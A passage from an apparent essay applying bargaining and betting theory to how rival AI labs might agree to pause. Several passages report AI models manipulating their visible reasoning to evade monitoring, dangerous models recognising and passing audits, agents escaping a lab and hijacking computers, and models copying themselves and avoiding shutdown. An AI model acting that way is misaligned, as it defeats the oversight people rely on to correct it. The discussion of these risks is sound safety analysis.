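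In one example, each player thinks it has a 75% chance of being chosen in any round, and holds this view as firmly as if it had already watched eight rounds and been chosen in six. Each round of delay costs 1% of the dollar. The players refuse every offer for nine rounds and agree in the tenth, after losing almost 9% of the dollar. Both can work out at the start when they will agree, but neither will settle sooner because each expects the next few rounds to change the other's mind.

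They settle before they agree about the odds. By the tenth round, their estimates of their own chances still add up to about 124%, and their optimism would take nearly 390 rounds to become negligible in Yildiz's sense. They settle because learning has slowed down and neither can expect to persuade the other quickly enough. The prospect of changing the other side's mind causes the delay. Had they held their opening views ten times as firmly, as if they had already seen 80 rounds, they would have agreed in the first round. Yildiz also found in a companion paper that players who are sure to stay optimistic for long enough agree at once.

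Some of this applies to the labs. A worried lab may expect the next incident to convince its rivals, and a relaxed lab may expect another year without disaster to calm the worried one. Both would then prefer to negotiate later. Yildiz (2011) adds in *Bargaining with Optimism* that optimistic parties facing a nearby deadline tend to wait until just before it to agree. That would be dangerous for labs, which don't know exactly when their deadline falls.

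The ten-audit example fits Yildiz's account less well. Yildiz's players disagree about how often each will be chosen but agree about what each choice shows, whereas A and B disagree about what an audit shows. B's probability of D would rise from 0.05 to 0.34 if the model failed the first audit and fall to 0.027 if it passed. A thinks a pass is so likely that it expects B to end up, on average, at 0.048, slightly further from A's own view. B in turn expects A to end up at 0.301. Neither lab expects the audit to bring the other closer to its own view, so neither has the reason to wait for it that Yildiz's players have.

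Yildiz's players lose a little of the dollar each round they wait, whereas labs that race while they wait for evidence risk the catastrophe itself. B also has a simpler reason to put off an agreement, because A already pauses without one.

### Two experiments on persuasion

Whether waiting helps depends on how much people change their minds when they argue about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute has studied this twice, with forecasters and specialists rather than lab executives. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on those threats and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by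 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree investigate the dispute together. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

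The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result.

The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so their behavior can't show how a typical group would behave. Such stubbornness also isn't universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars in other fields about their own adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that the answer was complicated.

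The participants did identify where they differed. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic and 88% for the median concerned participant). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their probabilities of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups had different priors, in nearly the textbook sense. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived.

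Three years on, the sceptics appear to have underestimated the pace of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers became known. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given it 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

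Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the public had most underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. AI researchers did better, though in a December 2024 survey their median date for AI solving a maths problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks readers would have done well to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18.

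Forecasters have responded to this record roughly as Blackwell and Dubins would predict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares ratings of AI's impact by 2040 that the same people gave nine months apart. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Superforecasters now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expect this by 2030.

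But the scale measures how much AI will matter, and a forecaster who expects it to matter enormously may still think it safe. In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The collaboration had already suggested that this was because progress in AI's abilities was a weak crux, since both groups expected very capable AI anyway. The sceptics' date of 2450 looks less plausible after the past three years, which ought to change their views somewhat. But we can't infer from their mistakes about speed how likely a highly capable model is to be dangerous.

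### What the labs' leaders say about the danger

The people who run the labs already expected rapid progress, and some of them changed their position in 2026 because of what they saw. Amodei, who gives the most specific warning, fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These agents would be as badly behaved as the ones that escaped from OpenAI in July, but more capable. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those risks.

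Six days before Amodei's essay, Pachocki (2026) also called for caution in *An Alien Mind*, but he stressed a different problem. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Alignment* means getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intend. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write before they answer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki thinks this method is becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at thinking without writing anything down. If he is right, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, which is close to Lab A's view of the audits.

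Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. Someone who reasons like this won't be much reassured by another year of well-behaved models.

Other staff worry about the remedy. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July letter although he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form pacing tools should take. In the worked example, such doubts would increase the downside of a joint pause without changing the probability of D.

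These statements are hard to convert into probabilities, because Amodei describes what a swarm *could* do and Pachocki describes how little confidence the labs have. The statements do show that the July break-in can mean different things to different people. Amodei warns that it is easy to dismiss as one company's failure, but says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A rival that blamed OpenAI's carelessness would think the break-in almost as likely if AI in general were safe as if it were dangerous, so it would barely change its estimate of the danger.

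### Choosing a trigger

As the worked example showed, Lab B will keep to a joint pause voluntarily only after seeing evidence that is about six times as likely if D is true as if D is false. The labs must use B's estimates of those likelihoods because B has to be convinced. An event that A considers a hundred times as likely if D is true will not persuade B to keep to the pause if B considers it only twice as likely.

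The required factor depends heavily on the starting probability. It would be about 31 from 0.01, and more than 260 from 0.0012, the sceptics' final estimate in the 2023 collaboration. Some labs may not have a precise starting probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability can hide that ignorance. If B's leaders thought any figure between 0.01 and 0.15 reasonable, the factor they needed could be anywhere from less than 2 to 31, and a cautious rival would plan for 31.

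In the audit example, B multiplies the odds of D by ten for each failure and roughly halves them for each pass. Two failures in ten audits would leave B's probability for D at 0.03, but three would raise it to 0.37, so B would have reason to accept "three or more failures out of ten" as a trigger. B estimates that a dangerous model would set it off 95% of the time and a safe one about 1% of the time.

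A would object to this trigger because it expects a dangerous model to recognise the audits. A thinks such a model would fail three or more of them only 7% of the time, so the trigger would miss 93% of dangerous models. The trigger therefore has to convince the sceptic if it occurs, and the worried party has to believe that it would probably occur in time. Audits would meet both conditions if both labs accepted that a model could not recognise them. If A agreed that a dangerous model would pass such an audit only half the time, both labs would consider a failure ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

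Real sceptics have named events that might serve as triggers. In the 2023 collaboration, one of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but expected to respond to such demonstrations. The institute calculated that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, averaged over every way the question might turn out. But a trigger matters for its effect if it happens, and an unlikely event can change a sceptic's mind completely even if its average effect is small.

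The labs should also agree on the trigger before anyone observes it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe two economists who read the same large estimate of how strongly people influence their peers. The one who expected a small effect is more likely to judge the method unreliable. A lab that stands to lose its lead has another reason to fault an inconvenient test. B will find it harder to dismiss the result if it has already written down how likely that result would be from a safe model and from a dangerous one.

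OpenAI has shown that a standard fixed in advance can change what a lab does. On 7 August, according to The Next Web, the company had to move its GPT-6 Astra model into more secure computing environments because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have "critical" hacking abilities under OpenAI's own safety framework. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed computing power went to OpenAI's other models, so the trigger redirected the company's work much more than it reduced it.

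Rival labs could compare in advance how they would interpret a trigger. In a survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict about the acceleration of AI progress and its effects on society if they saw each of several hypothetical evaluation results. Labs could ask each other the same kind of question about D. If B answered that a proposed trigger would raise its probability of D only to 0.15, A would know before signing that the trigger alone could not keep B to a pause.

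## Bets and bargains between parties who disagree

If evidence doesn't persuade Lab B to pause, Lab A can compensate it for pausing. In the worked example, A pauses whatever B does and B continues, an outcome that A values at −25 and B at 7.5. If B paused as well, each would get −2. A would gain 23 units by its own estimate and B would lose 9.5 by its own, so compensation worth between 9.5 and 23 units would leave both better off. A could offer money, computing power or access to its research, but not restraint, because it already pauses whatever B does.

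B will agree to pause for little in return because it thinks the danger is small, and A will offer a lot because it thinks the danger is large. Economists have long distrusted such exchanges, because a party eager to take the other side of a trade may know something the first party does not.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, begin with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. They prove that private information gives traders no reason to trade under four assumptions:

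1. Nobody likes risk for its own sake.
2. Before the information arrived, the traders had already made every exchange that could help some of them without hurting others.
3. They agree on how likely each piece of information would be if the harvest were good and if it were bad, though they may disagree about how likely a good harvest is.
4. When they trade, it is common knowledge that the exchange is feasible and that everyone is willing.

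Every trader is then indifferent between trading and not trading, and traders who strictly dislike risk don't trade at all.

The proof resembles Aumann's. If everyone's willingness to trade is common knowledge, each trader expects to at least break even in each of her cells inside R, the set of states reachable from the true one. If one trader expected to gain, they could all have agreed, before any information arrived, to make this exchange whenever the true state lay in R, which would have helped that trader and hurt nobody. The second assumption rules out any such remaining opportunity, so no trader expects to gain. The third assumption stops traders from gaining by betting on the information itself. Labs A and B violate it because A thinks a dangerous model passes an audit with probability 0.9 and B thinks the probability is 0.5.

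Milgrom and Stokey illustrate the reasoning with a bet between Ann and Bob. Bob pays Ann a dollar if the harvest is good, and she pays him a dollar if it is bad. There are five possible signals about the harvest. Ann and Bob agree on all the probabilities, but each of them has some signals they can't tell apart.

| Signal | Probability of the signal | Chance of a good harvest | Signals Ann considers possible | Signals Bob considers possible |
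|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4, 5 |

The true signal is 3. Ann puts the chance of a good harvest at two thirds and Bob puts it at one third, so both want the bet. But Bob would refuse it if he saw signal 1. If Ann couldn't tell 1 from 2, she would infer from Bob's acceptance that the signal was 2, where she would probably lose, so she would refuse too. Similarly, Ann would refuse if she saw signal 5, so Bob would refuse if he couldn't tell 4 from 5. Ann, who can't tell 3 from 4, can therefore work out that Bob will accept only if the signal is 3. The bet is then even, so anyone who dislikes risk will decline it. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him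 as a member.

*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) applied the idea to two negotiators who share a prior and know how each other's information is organised. When they discuss whether to accept a proposed bet, they reveal enough information that at least one of them will turn it down.

A common prior would rule out a pure bet between the labs, but it wouldn't rule out paying B to pause, because the labs don't satisfy the second assumption. Their payoffs add up to −100q when A pauses and B continues, and to −4 when both pause. If the labs shared any probability q above 0.04, a pause by B would raise their total payoff, and they could divide the gain.

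### Disagreement as a reason to trade

The theorem has a converse. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, states that risk-neutral people have no mutually acceptable trade if and only if they have a common prior. So without a common prior, they can find a bet that each of them expects to win. Morris traces the result to his 1991 thesis and to earlier work by Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle that implied it. He published it in an appendix to *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (1994) because that paper concentrates on risk-averse traders.

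*Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet, 1998) gives the shortest proof, which is geometric. Ann has one posterior for each cell of her information, and any prior that fits them is a weighted average of them. Her possible priors therefore form a solid shape with her posteriors at the corners, and Bob's form another. A common prior is a point in both shapes. If the shapes don't touch, a flat surface fits between them, and its equation gives a list of payments, one for each state. Ann expects to gain from these payments in every one of her cells, and Bob expects to gain from the opposite payments in every one of his. Since this is true at every state, it is common knowledge that both expect to gain.

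In the simplest case, A gives some event a probability of 0.40 and B gives it 0.10. If B sells A a ticket for 0.25 that pays 1 if the event occurs, each expects a profit of 0.15.

The converse assumes that people can bet on anything, including what the other side knows. Morris shows that if they can bet only on outcomes, and not on each other's information, some disagreements no longer lead to a trade. Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, extended the converse to models with infinitely many states, but only under a technical condition (compactness) that he showed cannot be dropped. Morris also noted, in lecture slides titled *Trade and Information* (2009), that the pair of theorems is somewhat circular, because if a common prior amounts to the absence of an acceptable bet, then the no-trade theorem reduces to the claim that people who cannot agree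 on a bet will not bet.

The same slides contain an example in which one side is openly better informed. Alice has a private clue about which of two equally likely states is true. She thinks the clue is right three times in four, and Bob thinks it is right two times in three. Bob agrees to pay her $24 if her prediction is correct, and she agrees to pay him $60 if it is wrong. Alice expects to make $3 and Bob expects to make $4. Bob accepts the bet despite her private information because he thinks he knows how reliable it is. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* concludes more generally that when people have different priors, the direction of trade depends on their disagreements, not their private information. A could likewise make a deal about B's models even though B knows them better, provided the labs disagreed about how good B's tests were.

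Markets let people trade on a disagreement repeatedly, which can push the price of an asset above what any of them would pay to hold it forever. In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978), two classes of investor trade a share that pays a $1 dividend or nothing each period. Everyone sees the same dividends, but each class is certain of its own view of how one dividend predicts the next. After a period with no dividend, one class would value the share at $1.33 if it had to hold it forever, and the other at $1.45. The share trades at about $1.85. The class with the lower valuation buys it, expecting a dividend soon, and plans to sell it to the other class, which will take that dividend as a sign of more to come. Harrison and Kreps forbid investors to sell shares they don't own, because their investors have unlimited wealth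 and would otherwise make unlimited side bets. They expected a weaker version of the effect without that ban.

Labs could also speculate in promises. B might sell A a promise to pause, expecting that A will later become less worried and let B buy the promise back for less than A paid. The price would then depend on B's guess about A's future opinions as well as B's view of the danger.

### Selling a promise to pause

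Suppose B offers to pause only if a model crosses an agreed capability threshold by June. A gives this trigger a probability of 0.40 and B gives it 0.10. Both think the trigger would give them no evidence about D, the claim that racing leads to catastrophe.

| B's promise | Least B would accept | Most A would pay |
|---|---|---|
| To pause whatever happens | 9.5 | 23 |
| To pause if the trigger occurs | 0.95 | 9.2 |
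| To pause if the trigger does not occur | 8.55 | 13.8 |

A values the if-then commitment in the second row at 40% of an unconditional pause, and B will sell it for 10% of the pause's price because B expects never to have to act. A lab that could not afford 9.5 units could still buy this commitment.

Part of this deal is a *speculative trade*, an exchange that both sides accept only because they assign different probabilities to what will happen. Suppose A paid B 15 units when the trigger occurred and B paused. Both would gain from that exchange, and neither would need to estimate how likely the trigger was. If A instead pays 4 units in advance, it has in effect added a bet in which A gives B 4 units now and B gives A 15 if the trigger occurs. A expects to make 2 units on this bet, and B expects to make 2.5.

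Paying in advance also weakens the promise. When the trigger occurs, B already has its 4 units. B was wrong about the trigger, but it still gives D a probability of 0.05, so it still expects to gain 9.5 by breaking its word. A lower price doesn't reduce this temptation. If B had given the trigger a 1% chance, it would have sold the promise for about a tenth of a unit and would still expect to gain 9.5 by breaking it.

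A can't even infer B's beliefs from the low price, because a lab that meant to break its promise would sell it for 1 unit however likely it thought the trigger was. If B meant to keep the promise, the price would be good evidence that B thought the trigger unlikely, since a lab that put the trigger's probability at 0.40 would want at least 3.8 units.

A could instead pay only after B had paused. B would then keep its promise for any payment above 9.5 units, but A would expect to spend at least 3.8 units (0.40 × 9.5) instead of 0.95, and B would have to trust A to pay unless a third party held the money. It would also help if the trigger were evidence about D. If the trigger raised B's probability of D from 0.05 to 0.15, pausing would cost B 4.5 units instead of 9.5, and B could sell the promise for 0.45. If the evidence were strong enough to meet the factor-of-six rule, B would not be tempted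 to break its promise.

Payment also creates bad incentives. A worried lab has a reason to pose as a sceptic, because a lab that secretly put D at 0.30 could collect at least 9.5 units for a pause it would have made anyway. Once the labs have signed, A gains and B loses if someone declares that the trigger has occurred, so neither lab should make that decision.

### What the labs can bet on

The most direct bet would be on catastrophe, but A could not collect if it won. B could offer A odds of a thousand to one at no cost, because it would have to pay only if neither lab had any use for money.

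Lending avoids this problem because the worried party gets its money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. A thinks the chance of catastrophe if A pauses and B continues is 15%, while B thinks it is 2.5%. Ignoring ordinary interest, B would lend A one unit for a repayment above 1.03 if they survived, and A would agree to repay up to 1.18. Doubts about A's solvency could easily push B's minimum above 1.18, and the loan would not make either lab more careful.

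Labs can more usefully bet on events whose outcome will be known while both labs still exist, or make payments and promises conditional on such events. The failed audits and METR findings already suggested as triggers would work.

Negotiation scholars call such arrangements *contingent agreements* and recommend them. David Lax and James Sebenius, in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), include different forecasts among the differences that negotiators can use to create value. A familiar example is the sale of a company whose owner expects higher profits than the buyer does. They can agree on a lower price now and a further payment if profits reach a target, without settling whose forecast is right. Max Bazerman and James Gillespie made a similar argument in *Betting on the Future* (1999), and added that a contingent contract can expose a bluff, because a negotiator who doesn't believe her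 own forecast won't want to stake money on it. They also warned that the two sides need a contract they can enforce and an outcome they can both observe.

Sebenius helped to explain why people with a common prior should refuse to bet on their private information, and he also advised negotiators to make use of their differences. The two positions are compatible, but a negotiator has to know whether a disagreement comes from different information or different priors. If A puts the probability of the trigger at 0.40 because it has seen unpublished test results, B should raise its price on hearing A's offer. If B has seen the same results and still puts the probability at 0.10, it can sell without worrying that A's offer reflects results it hasn't seen.

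### Do both sides really gain?

Two people who trade apples for bananas because their tastes differ can both be better off, but when people trade because their probabilities differ, at least one of them has misjudged the odds. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for cases like this, where people agree on what to do but for reasons that cannot all be right. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident. Mongin argued that society has no reason to respect such an agreement merely because it is unanimous.

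His objection applies to the promise that B sold for 4 units. A accepts that price because it thinks the trigger is fairly likely, and B accepts it because it thinks the trigger is unlikely, so they can't both have made a good bet. The objection also counts against racing. Two labs that each expected to win a race might both turn down a pause, and their agreement to refuse it would be as spurious as the agreement between the two sides in Mongin's war.

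Economists have since proposed tests to separate real gains from spurious ones. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept a trade if everyone involved wants it and some single set of probabilities would also make them all want it. In one of their examples, Ann and Bill each bet a dollar on the price of oil. The bet fails the test because no single probability makes both expect to win. In another, an inventor who is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed sells half the profit to an investor who thinks its chance is 30%. That trade passes because she wants to share the risk and both would still gain if they agreed on either figure.

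They also prove that no pure bet can pass the test. A bet only moves money between people, so under any shared set of probabilities their expected gains sum to at most zero. People who dislike risk will accept a bet only if they expect to make money, and they can't all expect that if they agree on the odds.

A's payment for an unconditional pause passes easily. If both labs put D at 0.30, B's pause would benefit A by 23 units and B by 3, so both would gain at any price up to 23. The if-then commitment also passes, under A's probabilities for both D and the trigger. But the test is lenient, because the bet hidden in the advance payment would fail on its own and passes only when packaged with a valuable pause. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their test, which allows any shared probabilities, even ones that nobody holds. Adding an imaginary state in which the trade brings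 everyone "eternal bliss" can therefore turn a failure into a pass. They defend the leniency as a cautious first step and point out that a regulator can apply the test without knowing what the parties believe.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a stricter test in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. They call an outcome *belief-neutral inefficient* if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. Slides by Brunnermeier and colleagues (2012) introduce the idea through a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about whether a pillow has natural or artificial filling. Each is 90% sure he is right and stakes $100. They have to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and they share the $50 cost of replacing it. If they split that cost equally, each expects to gain $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

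When two labs can pay each other freely, the test compares their combined payoffs. B's pause raises the total by 100q − 4 units, which is 1 unit at B's probability of q = 0.05, 26 units at A's 0.30, and something in between for every average of the two. Leaving B to race alone is therefore belief-neutral inefficient, but only by 1 unit at B's probability. If B's probability were 0.03, the pause would lower the total by 1 unit by B's estimate and raise it by 26 by A's, so the test would not rank the outcomes. The labs would still want to trade, because B would pause for 10.5 units and A would pay up to 23.

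| Arrangement | Could both gain under one shared set of probabilities? | Does the total rise under every average of the labs' beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| A bet on the trigger alone | No | No |
| A pays B to pause | Yes | Yes |
| A pays B to pause, with B's probability at 0.03 | Yes | No |
| A pays B in advance to pause if the trigger occurs | Yes | Yes |

The if-then commitment raises the total by 0.1 units under B's beliefs and 10.4 under A's. An unconditional pause raises it more under both, so the if-then commitment makes sense mainly for a buyer that can't afford an unconditional pause.

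Gilboa and colleagues object to limiting the test to averages of the parties' beliefs. They argue that if at least one party must be wrong, both might be. The true probability of D might be 0.01, in which case B's pause would lower the labs' combined payoff by 3 units. It might also be higher than either lab thinks.

None of these calculations includes people outside the labs, who would also suffer in a catastrophe. If D is true, B's pause removes a 50% chance of disaster for everyone. This benefit is the best reply to the charge of spurious unanimity. A may have paid too much, or B may have accepted too little, but the payment only moves resources between the two companies. The charge is more serious against a bet on the trigger with no pause attached, which protects nobody and could leave one lab with less to spend on safety.

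### A bargain that rewards the better forecaster

So far this section has considered labs that trade only once. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch studied two parties with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both of them over time. He assumed that their situation is common knowledge between them, and proved that an efficient bargain requires the machine to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and to keep shifting priority towards whichever party better predicted what the machine has observed.

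The reason is a short piece of algebra. An efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected payoffs, with weights that reflect their bargaining power. A's expected payoff is a sum over everything that might be observed, in which each term includes the probability that A gave to that observation. So once a particular observation o has arrived, the plan must choose the action that maximises

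w_A × P_A(o) × (A's expected payoff given o) + w_B × P_B(o) × (B's expected payoff given o).

Here w_A and w_B are the labs' starting weights, and P_A(o) and P_B(o) are the probabilities they gave to o in advance. After each observation, the plan in effect multiplies each lab's weight by the probability that lab had given to that observation.

An if-then commitment is a simple case. Suppose A has paid B as much as it can, and the resulting plan gives B three times A's weight. B's pause is worth 23 to A and leaves B worse off by 9.5, so the plan should have B pause whenever the ratio of A's weight to B's is above about 0.41. The ratio starts at 0.33. If the trigger occurs, the plan multiplies A's weight by 0.40 and B's by 0.10, which raises the ratio to 1.33, and B must pause. If it doesn't occur, the factors are 0.60 and 0.90, the ratio falls to 0.22, and B may continue. Neither lab learns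 anything about D from the trigger, and when B has to pause, it is because A made the better forecast.

The results in the ten-audit example would also shift the weights. A gave ten straight passes a probability of 0.52 and B gave them 0.57, so that result would raise B's weight by only 9% relative to A's. If the model passed 90 audits out of 100, A would have given that record about three times the probability B did, and A's relative weight would roughly triple. The labs would disagree more sharply than before about whether the model was dangerous, but the bargain would determine whose view counted for more.

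A machine can carry out such a plan whatever its makers later think of it, but labs can abandon it. Each lab signs because it expects the weights to move in its favour, so one of them is likely to be disappointed, and that lab must then give up more. After the trigger, B would have to accept a loss of 9.5 units because of a danger it still considers unlikely. B could argue that one surprise proves little, since events with a probability of 0.10 do happen.

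A worried lab would also have a reason to leave the agreement. Suppose the same trigger could occur in each of several periods, with the same payoffs each time, and neither lab changed its probabilities. Each quiet period, in which the trigger did not occur, would multiply A's relative weight by two thirds. After three quiet periods, the efficient plan would let B continue even if the trigger occurred in the fourth, although A would still assign D a probability of 0.30. If the labs learned from the quiet periods, their forecasts of the trigger would move closer together and the weights would shift more slowly. A's protection would still weaken with each quiet period, even though A would not regard those periods as evidence that the danger had gone.

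The labs could limit how far the weights move, so that neither has to give up more than it would lose by leaving. This would reduce the gain each expected at the start. With the payoffs in the example, B would stay after the trigger only if it would lose more than 9.5 units by leaving, and the bargain itself does not impose that loss.

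## What makes a lab's promise binding

Lab B will keep a promise to pause only if something outside the bargain makes breaking it cost at least 9.5 units.

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people make promises and threats believable by visibly giving up the freedom to do otherwise. An army that burns the bridge behind it can credibly threaten to stand its ground because it can no longer retreat. Schelling noticed that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges, and he wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A company that nobody could take to court would struggle to find lenders.

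Talk alone doesn't make a promise binding. Robert Aumann made this point in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) with a game in which two players each choose between cooperating and playing safe. Each gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both play safe. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. If they agree to cooperate, neither gains by breaking the agreement as long as she trusts the other to keep it. But a player who intends to play safe also wants the other to cooperate, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would promise to cooperate whatever she intended to do, so the other player learns nothing from her promise.

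B is in the same position. A's pause is worth 10.5 units to B if B also pauses and 12.5 if B races, so B has slightly more reason to want A's trust if B plans to betray it. Real people are more trusting and trustworthy than the argument implies. Gary Charness tested games of this kind in 2000 and found that messages sent before the choice made cooperation much more common. But his subjects played for small sums. Also, Aumann's players, unlike B, have no reason to break an agreement they expect the other side to keep.

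### How large a penalty

A fine deters B if its size multiplied by the probability that B will have to pay it is at least 9.5 units. If B thinks it would be caught half the time, the fine must be at least 19 units.

| Lab's own estimate of the chance of paying | Fine that binds Lab B | Fine that binds a lab with any q |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.6 | 13.3 |
| 50% | 19 | 24 |
| 10% | 95 | 120 |

B decides whether to keep its promise using its own estimate of the chance of getting caught, not A's. Suppose the labs agree on a fine of 11 units. A believes the auditors would catch nine breaches in ten, so it calculates an expected penalty of 9.9 units and relies on the promise. If B knows of a data centre that the auditors have never visited and puts the chance at one in ten, it expects to pay 1.1 units and breaks its promise. Disagreement about the auditors can therefore be as damaging as disagreement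 about D, the claim that racing leads to catastrophe.

The last column of the table is more encouraging. A lab gains 12 − 50q by racing when its rival pauses and 10 − 50q when its rival races, so the gain is never more than 12. An expected penalty above 12 units makes pausing the better choice for every lab, including one that thinks D is impossible. With a penalty that large, the labs don't need to share a prior or know each other's beliefs about the danger, but they do need a reasonable idea of what a lead in the market is worth, since most of the 12 units come from that lead.

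Large fines also have limits. A company can't pay more than it owns, and in the example a fine of 95 units is almost as bad for B as the catastrophe, which is a loss of 100. Nobody can collect a fine after a catastrophe, or perhaps from a company whose lead has made it too powerful to sue. Raising the chance of detection is usually safer than multiplying the fine.

### Retaliation

If no court imposes the penalty, the labs might impose it on each other. Suppose they face the same choice repeatedly, perhaps once per model generation, and receive the payoffs in the worked example each time. We ignore for now that a catastrophe would end the game. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff received one period later.

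In the first case, two labs both put D at 0.05. Each promises to pause as long as the other does, and to race forever after a breach. A lab that breaks the pause gains 9.5 units at once, then loses 3 in every later period because its payoff is −5 instead of −2. Those later losses have a present value of 3δ/(1 − δ), so a lab gains nothing overall by breaking the pause if δ is at least 0.76.

Most companies value next year's profits at more than 76% of this year's. But δ also depends on the chance that there is no next period. If the labs discount by 5% a period and also see more than a 20% chance each period that someone will win the race outright, δ falls below 0.76 and the pause can't be sustained. Secrecy also makes the pause harder to sustain. A lab that can hide a breach for four periods collects 7.5 units in each of them, which raises the required discount factor to about 0.93.

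The same threat does not deter B when its rival is A. After a breach, each lab would go back to doing what suits it in a single period, and A, with its probability at 0.30, would still pause. B would then get 7.5 units in every period instead of −2. A would have to race to punish B, even though it would prefer to pause.

A could announce that it will race for a fixed number of periods after a breach and then return to the pause. B would lose 3 units in each of those periods, so it would take four to outweigh the 9.5 it gained, or five if δ is 0.9. A would also lose 5 units per period, by its own estimate. It would still carry out the threat if B would resume pausing only after A had raced for the full five periods. With δ at 0.9, five periods of racing followed by a lasting joint pause are worth an average of about −13.5 a period to A, compared with −25 if it lets B race alone indefinitely.

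If D is true, the first period of joint racing ends in a catastrophe, which ends the game and leaves no pause to return to. A puts the chance of this at 30%, so punishing B by racing would mean running the risk that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Once B had broken its promise, both labs would also do better to forgive the breach and resume the pause at once, and B can foresee this. A could more easily carry out a milder punishment, such as cutting off B's access to A's safety research, but that works only if B loses 9.5 units as a result.

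### What rivals may lawfully agree

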